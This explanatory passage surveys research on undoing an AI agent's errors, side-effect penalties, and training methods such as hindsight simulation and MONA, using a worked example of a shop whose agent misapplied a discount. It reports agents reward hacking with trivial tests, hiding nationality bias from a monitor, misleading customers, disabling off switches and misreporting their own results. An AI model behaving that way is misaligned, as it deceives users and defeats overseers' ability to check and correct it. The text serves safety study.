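Changes to the shop's price table are also awkward to undo because a colleague has since edited it. Waghmare and Sufi, who proposed the scheme for labelling tools by reversibility, ran a set of small recovery experiments on this kind of problem. In the first, an agent edited a text file, and in some versions another person then edited it too. The researchers compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit.

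| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved file | Restore only if nobody has changed it since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edits a different paragraph | Their work is lost | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, their work kept |
| Someone edits the same line | Their work is lost | File left alone | File left alone |

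A three-way merge compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version to separate the agent's changes from someone else's. If the changes are in different places, it can remove the agent's and keep the other person's. If they overlap, no mechanical rule can determine what the line should now contain, so the merge leaves the decision to a person.

Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of software, gave a similar result. Each saved set of changes is a commit, and a common undo command moves the project back by one commit. This worked when the agent's commit was the latest. If a contributor had made another commit since, the command removed the contributor's commit from the current line of history and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file stayed on the disk. Checking first that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this mistake. Undoing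 a commit that completed a merge restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress.

In SQLite, a small database system, an agent created a table and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but also destroyed the other user's row. A test that only compared the database with its starting state would have passed. Recovery tests therefore need to check separately that other people's later work has survived.

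Changing a value back went better, provided someone had recorded the old value and the undo command restored it only if the current value was still the one the agent had written. When another user had since changed the same row, the command left the newer value in place.

The last experiment covered unsaved text in a browser tab that the agent had closed. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text in a richer editor, while a page that saved every change locally kept everything. The difference between browsers may not come from the browsers themselves, because Waghmare and Sufi automated them in different ways. But an undo method that works on one computer may not exist on another, so it is worth testing before anyone relies on it.

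These were all small artificial cases, chosen to test particular claims, so they don't show how often recovery fails in practice. The edits also happened one after another, and even the guarded methods might fail if two people changed a file at the same moment.

### Repairing the shop

The repair can start as soon as the overseer has halted the agent and its helper and saved copies of both logs where neither agent nor helper can alter them.

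The overseer first stops the pending effects by pausing the 400 refunds and disabling the 02:00 job. The wrong prices are more urgent, because customers are ordering at those prices now. But pausing the refunds and disabling the job take only about a minute each, and someone absorbed in the price table could forget them until after 18:00.

**Prices come next.** Restoring the 9:00 table would erase the colleague's 12 edits and bring back the pricing error that the agent was there to fix. Instead, someone has to work out the correct prices from the discount rule and write each one only if the current price is still the agent's, the same kind of condition that worked in SQLite. That repairs every price except the colleague's 12. The colleague then has to say whether those 12 were based on the agent's figures, because the table doesn't show this. If the correct prices will take an hour to work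 out, the shop could stop selling the affected products in the meantime.

**Refunds have to be right before anyone writes to customers.** With the corrected rule, a program can calculate what each of the 400 customers is owed and compare it with the refund in the queue. The overseer releases the 300 correct refunds, worth $4,500, in time for 18:00. The other 100 need cancelling and replacing. If the harness bases its reference numbers on the order number alone, the payment company may mistake a corrected refund for a duplicate and ignore it, so the reference number should also include the version of the calculation.

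The emails come next. Only the 100 customers who were told the wrong amount need a correction, and each should get one message with the final figure. A customer who has already spent the promised money or complained in public may need more than a message. The 600 customers the agent never reached can wait for a new run, which should start from a list of what each customer has already received rather than from a copy of the agent restored to its 9:00 state.

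**Some of the damage will remain after the repair.** The overseer should write down which orders went through at the wrong prices, which of the 12 edits are still in doubt, what the helper did and who is handling each item. The record should also include two later checks. Someone should confirm after 18:00 that only the right refunds settled, and confirm the next morning that the 02:00 job didn't run and the prices haven't changed. Without those checks, the shop would be trusting the repair because every command reported success, which is the same reason it trusted the agent at 9:39.

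### Who should do the repair

The reason to use the original agent, as with the clean-up after a halt, is that its context holds the details of what it did. But its context also holds the misreading, and in the AgentRewind experiments agents did much worse when the failed attempt stayed in their context. The shop's agent might accept the corrected rule and still rely on a list of customers it drew up under the old one. The UndoBench results also suggest that an agent that is good at the original task may not be good at repair.

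Agents can sometimes recover from their own failures. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs in which an agent had got stuck and gave the same agent another try from the same point. It finished 8% of them by carrying on and 30% when it could rewind. The other 70% still failed, even with a program checking every submission. An agent repairing the shop would have no such program to detect that customer 212's refund was still wrong.

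The agent's report on its own repair is weak evidence too. *Towards an Agent Operating System* lists fabricated success and deleted evidence among the ways agents fail, and recommends a log the agent can't alter. Some models in the ROGUE-AI tests left harm out of their final messages, which gives some reason to take this risk seriously.

STRATUS avoids much of the problem because its undo agent makes almost no decisions. It works through a list of recorded changes and reverses each one. In the shop, an agent like this could handle steps that need no judgement, such as pausing everything the first agent queued or disabling the job it created, but it couldn't work out what customer 212 is owed. That decision needs a person, or a new agent that starts with the correct rule, the log and the current state of each system, but not the first agent's reasoning.

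No published experiment seems to have compared the original agent, a fresh agent and a person on the same repair. Yu and colleagues come closest, since their reviewer used the same model as the agent it reviewed. On the science tasks, reviewing only when the agent asked gave a success rate of 73.4%, against 76.8% for the full method, which also scheduled reviews. But combining requests with reviews at fixed intervals gave only 69.0%, so a second opinion doesn't always improve results.

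The choice probably matters less when the result is easier to check. If a program can recalculate every refund, for example, it matters less who queued the corrections. No similar check exists for the helper, and the first agent may hold the only account of why it started the helper and what it expected back. The overseer should switch off the first agent's access to the shop's systems, then get that account from it before anyone clears its context.

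## Penalising side effects that have not happened yet

An overseer can repair damage only after an agent has caused it. Another approach is to discourage the damage by taking points off the agent's score for changes its task didn't require. Researchers worked out most of the theory between 2017 and 2021, for simple agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards in small simulated worlds. Some of these penalties apply as soon as the agent sets a harm in motion, before any damage occurs.

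### Scoring an agent for what it disturbs

It is much easier to say what an agent should do than to list everything it should leave alone. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a room quickly, with a vase on the shortest path. If its reward depends only on speed, it will walk through the vase.

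An impact penalty changes the reward for each step to

*r* − β*d*(*s*; *s*′),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the present state of the world, *s*′ is a baseline state to compare it with, *d* is the distance between the two, and β is a weight.

A penalty is more flexible than a ban on irreversible changes, which would stop an agent from making an omelette because it would have to break eggs. If the penalty is weighted suitably, the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a few seconds by walking through the vase isn't worth the penalty for breaking it.

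### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This works badly if anything besides the agent is changing the world. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent's only task is to walk to a goal square. But eating the sushi is irreversible, and the agent is penalised for the change whoever causes it, so it takes the dish off the belt. They call this behaviour interference. In the shop, an agent scored against the 9:00 state would have a reason to reverse the colleague's 12 edits.

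The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. However, this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own work, which is called offsetting. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it falls off the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so the intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalised for it at every later step. Its best plan is to take the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back. If the shop's agent earned a single reward for each price it corrected, it could likewise gain by restoring the wrong price afterwards.

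The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action. The penalty applies to each change once, when the agent makes it, so reversing the change later does not reduce the penalty.

### Two ways to measure the distance

One measure of distance from the baseline is whether the agent could still return to it. This measure gives any irreversible change the maximum penalty, so breaking one vase is penalised as much as breaking a hundred. Once the agent has broken one vase, the penalty gives it no reason to spare the others.

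Relative reachability measures how many possible states the agent has put out of reach. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. It equals 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and optionally something in between if the journey takes time. Then

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *z*) − *R*(*s*; *z*), 0),

where the sum runs over every possible state *z*, and |*S*| is the number of states.

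For example, two vases have four possible states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With both intact, the agent can reach all four. If travel time doesn't count, breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable, so the distance is 2/4 = 0.5. Breaking both makes three unreachable, so the distance is 3/4 = 0.75.

Attainable utility replaces the possible states with a set of possible goals, *G*:

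*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*G*|) Σ |*V*ᵍ(*s*′) − *V*ᵍ(*s*)|,

where *V*ᵍ(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from state *s* if *g* were its goal. Because the formula uses absolute differences, the agent pays for gaining abilities as well as for losing them.

The goals don't have to matter to anyone. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that randomly generated goals still led to cautious, effective behaviour. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single random goal in SafeLife, a set of larger simulated worlds in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. Their agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects. SafeLife is a more relevant test than a room with a vase, because one disturbance there can keep spreading after the agent has moved on.

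### Harm that is still on its way

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent puts an intact vase on the belt. One step later the vase is still intact, as it would have been if the agent had done nothing, so comparing the vase's condition shows no difference. When the vase later falls and breaks, the agent still isn't penalised, because the vase also breaks in the baseline, which now starts from a moment when the vase was already on the belt.

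Inaction rollouts fix this problem by projecting what would happen from a given moment if the agent did nothing more. After each action, the system makes one projection from the present state and another from the baseline state. In the first, the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks, while in the second it was never on the belt.

An earlier method compared the two projections at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after that. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare them at every later step, giving distant steps less weight. The rollout value of a state is

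*RV* = (1 − γ)(*V*₀ + γ*V*₁ + γ²*V*₂ + …),

where *V*ₖ is the value of the projected state after *k* steps of inaction, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The penalty depends on the difference between the two rollout values.

Suppose the only thing of value is the vase, worth 1 while intact and 0 once broken. The rollout value is 1 if the agent leaves the vase alone, and 1 − γⁿ if the agent puts it on the belt and it breaks after *n* steps. The unweighted difference is γⁿ. The table uses γ = 0.9.

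| Steps until the vase breaks | Penalty from immediate comparison | Penalty with inaction rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.005 |

The rollouts work well for harm that is two steps away, but the penalty for distant harm is close to zero. Breaking the vase at once incurs a penalty of 1, about 200 times the penalty for letting it break 50 steps later. An agent that gains something from the breakage would therefore do better to delay it, and an overseer would probably take longer to notice.

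A designer can bring γ closer to 1, but the right value depends on how long a step lasts. If each step is a minute, the shop's 02:00 job is 980 steps away at 9:40. With γ = 0.99, harm that distant has a weight of about 0.00005. Giving it half the weight of immediate harm would require a γ of about 0.9993, and the projections would then have to stay accurate for a day or more. The single-moment comparison has a similar difficulty. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) points out that the projection has to run long enough to include the delayed effects.

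### What the gridworld experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalties in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of a few squares. Besides the sushi and vase rooms, they used one where a box blocks the way. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer path pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. The researchers trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, picked the best of eight weights for each penalty, and averaged the results over 20 repeats.

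The table shows whether relative reachability, in the version where travel time counts, led to the desired behaviour.

| Room | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: leave the dish alone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vase: keep it off the belt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Box: keep it movable | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Attainable utility gave a similar pattern. The simpler measure, whether the agent could return to the baseline, failed the box task with every baseline because the agent cannot restore the room exactly after taking either path. It passed the sushi task with the starting-state baseline, but only because the belt moved whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and interfering could not reduce it.

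Another test checked whether an agent would disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both failed to prevent this when they counted only losses of ability, but prevented it when they also counted gains. However, counting gains can discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

These experiments are good evidence about the incentives each baseline creates but weak evidence about delayed harm. None of the three rooms rewards the agent for starting something that causes damage later. The system also had a perfect simulator for projecting the results of doing nothing, and nobody has such a simulator for a shop.

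### Whether an agent should undo its own effects

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues argued against the stepwise baseline in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house.

Inaction rollouts penalise the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, because they project what would happen if it then did nothing. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent later closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so the agent leaves the door open and the vase breaks. If the baseline is instead that the agent never left home, closing the door avoids a penalty.

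Closing the door is a desirable kind of offsetting, because the open door was only a means of getting to the store. Undoing the vase's removal from the belt is undesirable, since that removal was the whole purpose of the earlier task. The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to do either, while the inaction baseline gives it a reason to do both.

The same problem would arise with the shop's refunds. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent would receive a penalty for each refund when it queued it, and cancelling the refund would not remove that penalty. With attainable utility, cancelling could even add a second penalty, because by 9:40 the default is that the refunds settle at 18:00, and stopping them changes that outcome.

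The 2020 paper proposes returning to the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. The designer rewards the agent for every moment the vase is intact, instead of once for taking it off the belt. If this reward is large enough, putting the vase back would lose the agent more reward than it would save in penalties. The agent would still have a reason to close the front door.

The paper combines this baseline with the future-task method, which rewards the agent for preserving what other people, or the agent itself, may later want to do in the same place. Suppose the agent would need *n* steps to complete some future task from the present state, and *n*′ steps from the baseline state. For that task it receives a bonus proportional to

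γ^max(*n*, *n*′).

The bonus shrinks if the agent makes the future task harder than it would be by default, but doesn't grow if the agent makes it easier. The agent therefore has no reason to save the sushi for a future task that needs it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that when nothing in the environment is random, no behaviour earns a larger total bonus than doing nothing. In that case, only the reward for its current task can give the agent a reason to act.

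The proof doesn't extend to random events. In the paper's example, a person who walks into a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let the person break the vase in those cases and avoid breaking it in the other 90%. A baseline that averages over both cases can't represent this, so the baseline would have to depend on what this particular person was going to do.

In gridworlds, an exact version of the method avoided both interference and side effects, but it ran out of memory in a puzzle with just three boxes and three coins. An approximate version using a small neural network could handle the puzzle and caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without the bonus.

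In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) agree that the agent should close the door, but they don't think a continuing reward solves the problem. A reward large enough to prevent bad offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. Some tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps earning rewards after it has finished has a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

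They also object that doing nothing isn't always safe. If an agent driving a car on a highway does nothing, the car will probably crash. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't help if the agent took over from a person while the car was already moving. The 2018 paper had raised a related difficulty. If a crash is the default outcome, the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

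According to the 2020 paper, the baseline represents what happens by default and doesn't have to be safe. Its purpose is to exclude outcomes the agent didn't cause. This is reasonable when the comparison begins before the agent has done anything, but much less convincing halfway through a job, when the agent's own actions may have made doing nothing dangerous. An agent idle from 9:00 would have left the shop with its old pricing error, but one that goes idle at 9:40 also leaves it with $6,000 about to go out.

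Naiff and Goel also see a risk in late offsetting, because other people may have made decisions based on the change. They suggest that a short period of offsetting might be a good compromise, since an agent should usually clean up temporary effects promptly. In the shop, even 40 minutes would be too long, because of the colleague's price edits.

### The question to ask at 9:40

An overseer can use an inaction rollout without a reward formula by asking what will happen from now on if the agent does nothing more. The overseer can also compare this with what would have happened if the agent had never started, to see how much of it the agent caused.

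| | Agent does nothing after 9:40 | Agent never started |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Customers keep paying the wrong prices, and the job reapplies the discount at 02:00 | The original pricing error continues |
| Emails | 400 customers have one, some perhaps with the wrong amount | No customer has one |
| Refunds | $6,000 leaves at 18:00 | No money leaves, and 1,000 customers get no refund |
| Helper | It carries on, unless the overseer counts it as part of the agent | It doesn't exist |

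The right-hand column shows the inaction baseline. The stepwise baseline would be almost useless here because it removes only the agent's last action. If that action queued one $15 refund, the two projections would differ by $15, and the shop would pay out the other $5,985 in both.

Only part of the difference between the columns is harm. In the repair described earlier, 300 of the 400 refunds were correct, so $4,500 of the $6,000 was money the shop wanted to pay. Lindner and colleagues make the same point with a chemical plant. If the penalty depends only on the mass of waste, the plant's controller will produce a small amount of toxic waste rather than a larger amount of something harmless. Somebody still has to decide which of the projected effects are bad.

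Lindner and colleagues also criticise the assumption that the agent does nothing more after its current action. For example, an agent that jumps can't plan its landing in such a projection. This is a fair objection to using the projection to score ordinary work, since it would penalise the shop's agent for each refund as though the agent would never send the email explaining it. But for an overseer considering a halt, the assumption is right, because halting the agent makes it true. The left-hand column also describes the outcome that must be acceptable for an agent to count as cautious in Carey and Everitt's sense.

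The overseer can find many of the pending effects in the payment queue, the scheduler and the list of running programs. The harness could compile these into a list, with their deadlines, before each check. The list doesn't need a discount factor, so the 02:00 job would be as prominent as anything due in the next minute. The list would leave out effects that no system records, such as a customer spending a refund before it arrives.

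### What researchers have tried with language-model agents

In March 2025, *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* judged that impact penalties were limited to simple settings such as gridworlds, because advanced agents work in environments that nobody can fully observe. A version of attainable utility that doesn't require a full description of the world has since come into use.

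Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the possible goals with scores from several smaller models. At each step, the agent rates its candidate actions. Each smaller model also scores them, along with a cautious default action *a*₀. The penalty for an action *a* is the total difference between its scores and those of the default:

Δ(*a*) = Σ |*q*ᵢ(*a*) − *q*ᵢ(*a*₀)|.

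The system picks the action with the highest value of *U*(*a*) − λΔ(*a*), where *U* is the agent's own rating and λ is the weight. It then adjusts the weight according to the result:

new λ = old λ + η(loss − α).

The loss measures how bad the result was, α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises after a bad result and falls slightly after a good one.

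The penalty was tested on text-based adventure games that involve ethical choices, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the scorers. In one game, the violation rate fell from 21.5% without the penalty to 12.7% with a target of 15%. The agent's reward was about the same, at 55.5 compared with 54.0. A stricter target of 5% lowered violations to 6.2%, but also lowered the reward to 39.5. The games have no option to do nothing, so the default was the action with the fewest violations. This avoids the problem of the driverless car, but somebody, or in this case another call to Sonnet, has to identify the safest action first.

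The penalty covers delayed harm only if the scoring models foresee it, and language models' forecasts are unreliable in the ways described earlier. Adjusting the weight also depends on learning the results. Overman and Bayati prove that if each result arrives at most *D* steps late, the average loss over the first *T* steps is no more than

α + (*K* + *D* + 1)/*T*,

where *K* depends on the starting weight, the size of the adjustments, and how large the weight must be before the agent always chooses the default. Over a long enough run, a fixed delay makes little difference. But the shop's agent takes about 20 actions a minute, so the 500 minutes from 9:40 until the refunds settle are equivalent to 10,000 actions. Its whole job takes about 2,000. The bound is then above 5, and a loss can't exceed 1, so it guarantees nothing. The weight also couldn't respond to a wrong refund until long after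 the agent had finished.

Overman and Bayati add that their method controls an average rate, so it is less suitable for very rare disasters.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that most other work uses side effects to test agents rather than to guide them. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a programming agent completes a harmless request but also causes damage, such as deleting unrelated files. The visible success may reassure the user, so the damage can go unnoticed.

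Some tests replace the baseline with a list of permitted changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets, and counted any change the user hadn't authorised. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Many of these cases involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. Without those tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%.

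Checking an agent's changes against a list of permissions doesn't require a forecast. If nobody had authorised the shop's agent to schedule jobs, the 02:00 job would count as a violation as soon as the agent created it. But the test doesn't measure harm. It checks only which object and fields the agent changed, so a refund to a customer on the list could count as authorised even if the amount was wrong.

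Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, come closer to an inaction rollout. They give an agent work that is already correct, then send it a message falsely blaming that work for a later problem. After the agent finishes responding, a program runs a fixed set of later events on the state the agent left behind, and the harm score is the share that fail. In one task, the program attempts 60 secure connections to a website, which all fail if the agent has removed or changed the site's certificate and otherwise all succeed.

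Of the 14 models tested in Claude Code, the worst model damaged correct work in 60% of runs. An overseer who wrongly tells an agent that it has made a mistake can therefore cause harm. The method partly addresses the earlier complaint that tests stop when the agent does. But its designers chose each task's later events in advance, so the test can't detect harm they didn't think of.

### Why the original penalties are hard to use directly

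The exact formula for relative reachability compares every possible state with every other. If each of the shop's 400 refunds can be either paid or cancelled, the refunds alone have 2⁴⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with 121 digits. Designers can use a sample of states or a few broad features instead, but they must then decide what matters, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

The projections also need a model of how other people and systems will respond. In a sensitive environment, almost any action changes many later details. Lindner and colleagues warn that penalising all these changes may stop the agent from acting, while lowering the penalty's weight may allow real harm as well as trivial changes.

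Naiff and Goel explain that an agent penalised for increasing its own abilities may be able to avoid the penalty by creating a separate helper that has the extra abilities instead. A penalty based on the state of the world would also count the helper's effects, provided the projection included them.

Finally, a designer has to choose the weight of the penalty. A common approach is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent completes its task. Lindner and colleagues point out that the useful range may be narrow, so a single reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to acting unsafely. Delayed effects also slow the search. If the harm takes a month to appear, a designer who waits to see the results before lowering the weight again would need a month for each setting.

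## Training on actions before their outcomes are known

Developers face a similar delay when they train an agent on the results of its work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If developers had scored the shop's agent from its log at 9:39, they would probably have rewarded it for misreading the discount rule.

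A developer who waits until the next morning can score the run on settled payments and customers' replies, but this is slow. If each round of training needs results from the version of the agent that the previous round produced, and results take a day, 1,000 rounds take nearly three years. Running many copies of the shop side by side gives more results per round but doesn't shorten the rounds.

A late score can also be wrong. Suppose the developer scores each run by how few complaints it gets. The agent could keep complaints low by paying the right refunds, or by writing emails so vague that customers don't notice they were underpaid. If the overseer can't tell the difference, training rewards both. The second approach is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer wouldn't want.

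### Feedback on steps and on outcomes

Outcome feedback gives a whole run one score. That score doesn't show which of the agent's 802 actions was responsible for the result, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this by using the final result to revise the estimated value of each earlier step.

Step feedback scores each action separately. In *ProCredit* (2026), the training system runs a task's acceptance checks while the agent is still working and credits any progress to the turn in which it happened. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, this gave the highest completion rate at all three model sizes tested, even with apps that weren't used in training. Reducing the credit for early turns made the results worse.

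*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) uses a teacher model that receives the feedback from each action. The agent learns to match the teacher's judgement without having that feedback in advance.

All three methods pass information from results back to actions, so they can't work until the results exist. When the shop's agent queues a refund, it receives only a message that the refund is in the queue. An acceptance check that counted refunds would have recorded progress 400 times.

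Step and outcome feedback are also less distinct than they sound. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes evidence that GRPO, an outcome-based training method, implicitly gives credit to individual steps. For delayed effects, this distinction matters less than what the evaluator knows about the future when giving a score and whether a later score can reward an earlier action. One proposal from January 2025 shows the evaluator a simulated future, while another from the same month takes nearly the opposite approach and keeps the consequences out of the score.

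### Judging after a simulated outcome

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, usually straight after reading them. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that these judgements can mislead when consequences come later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains how training can make this worse. An immediate rating depends on the outcome the evaluator expects, and the model's answer can change that expectation. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by making its user too optimistic.

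Their alternative is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS):

1. A real or simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
2. A world model simulates the consequences, such as whether the television has the feature the user needs.
3. The evaluator judges the chatbot's service after seeing both the conversation and the simulated outcome.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on those judgements in the usual way.

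If *U* is the benefit to the user and *s* is the true state of the world, the two kinds of feedback estimate

- immediate feedback: E[*U*], with *s* drawn from what the user believes after the conversation
- hindsight feedback: E[*U*], with *s* drawn from the world model.

The chatbot can change what the user believes but not the world model's estimate of *s*, as long as the world model never reads the conversation. A poor world model will still make mistakes, and the chatbot could learn to steer users towards choices that the world model rates too highly.

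The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees *N* steps of what follows, the error in comparing two versions of the chatbot is at most

γ^(*N* + 1) × (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ)/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and *r*ₘₐₓ and *r*ₘᵢₙ are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, 50 steps bring the bound below 0.05. But a γ that low gives distant harm almost no weight, as it did for the side-effect penalties. With γ = 0.999, reaching the same bound takes about 9,900 steps. The proof also assumes that the outcomes shown are accurate.

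### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on chatbots that advised people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each case the user chose among three options or declined them all. The chatbot could see each option's price and eight features, but the user had to ask about them.

They scored the user's benefit as 0 for choosing nothing and −1 for an option without the required feature. For a suitable option, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C had it and cost $1,860 and $1,438. The listing for option B, at $1,010, didn't give a resolution. Buying C would score 1 and buying A would score 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer chose B. The one trained with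 hindsight recommended C.

The table shows the shopping results for a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. A larger model played the customers and evaluators. Both scores run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback in training | Satisfaction | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

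With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the benefit fell. Even the weaker simulator corrected most of this. A benefit of 0.18 is still modest, since a customer who never bought anything would score 0.

A study with 200 people gave a similar result. Each person did one shopping task with a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B, rated it, learned whether the product they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers then chose whether to keep the product.

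| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, a person's first rating did not correlate significantly with how much they benefited.

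This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can reward misleading advice, but weaker evidence about long delays. The participants learned the outcome within a study that took about five minutes, and they weren't buying anything for themselves. The outcome was also a single fact that the chatbot already had, so a simulator had little to predict. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture the consequences of longer, multi-stage processes. The shop's refunds and scheduled job are closer to those.

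### Approving a step without waiting for its result

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) are more worried about an agent that learns to set up a reward hack over several steps. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent to maximize only the score for its current step. An overseer supplies the foresight by including in that score a judgement of how useful the step will be later.

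In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in situation *s*ᵢ learns to choose the action *a* that maximises

*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*) + E[γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …],

which is the reward for this step plus the discounted rewards for all later ones. Under MONA it maximises

*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval. Nothing that happens later changes the score for this step.

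Suppose the shop's agent first writes the tests that its refunds must pass, then queues the refunds. The overseer likes thorough tests better, but weak tests are easier to pass. With invented scores and no discounting, the first step looks like this:

| First step | Approval | Expected reward for the second step | Ordinary total | MONA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
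| Weak tests | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

MONA favours the thorough tests over the weak ones that ordinary training favours for their later reward, even if the overseer never realises that weak tests could be used to cheat.

### Three environments for multi-step cheating

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which an agent could gain by cheating over more than one step. In their main comparisons, both kinds of training used the same feedback, but only ordinary training let later rewards count towards earlier actions.

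**Writing tests and code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned a lower training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers repeated each kind of training ten times.

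**Deciding on loans.** The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers rigged the correct answers to match nationality every time and the applicant's finances 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

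The MONA agent reached roughly that score. The ordinary agent exceeded it by learning to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. A monitor looking for references to nationality found almost none. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and left everything else unchanged, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's didn't.

The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. The researchers think the model was already unlikely to mention nationality before this training.

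An agent on a four-by-four grid earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the attempt when it detected a box going in, so the agent was meant to push in only one. It could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data that Farquhar and colleagues released for a neural-network version. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of attempts and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of attempts.

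The first two environments have only two steps, and the third is a toy problem. They show that scoring each step doesn't prevent multi-step cheating if training still credits earlier steps with later rewards, but not how MONA would perform on a run of several hours.

### What the overseer has to supply

MONA doesn't prevent an agent from cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The agent also has an incentive to make each step look good to the overseer. The shop's agent scheduled the 02:00 job in one step, so MONA would discourage this action only if the overseer recognised the problem from that step.

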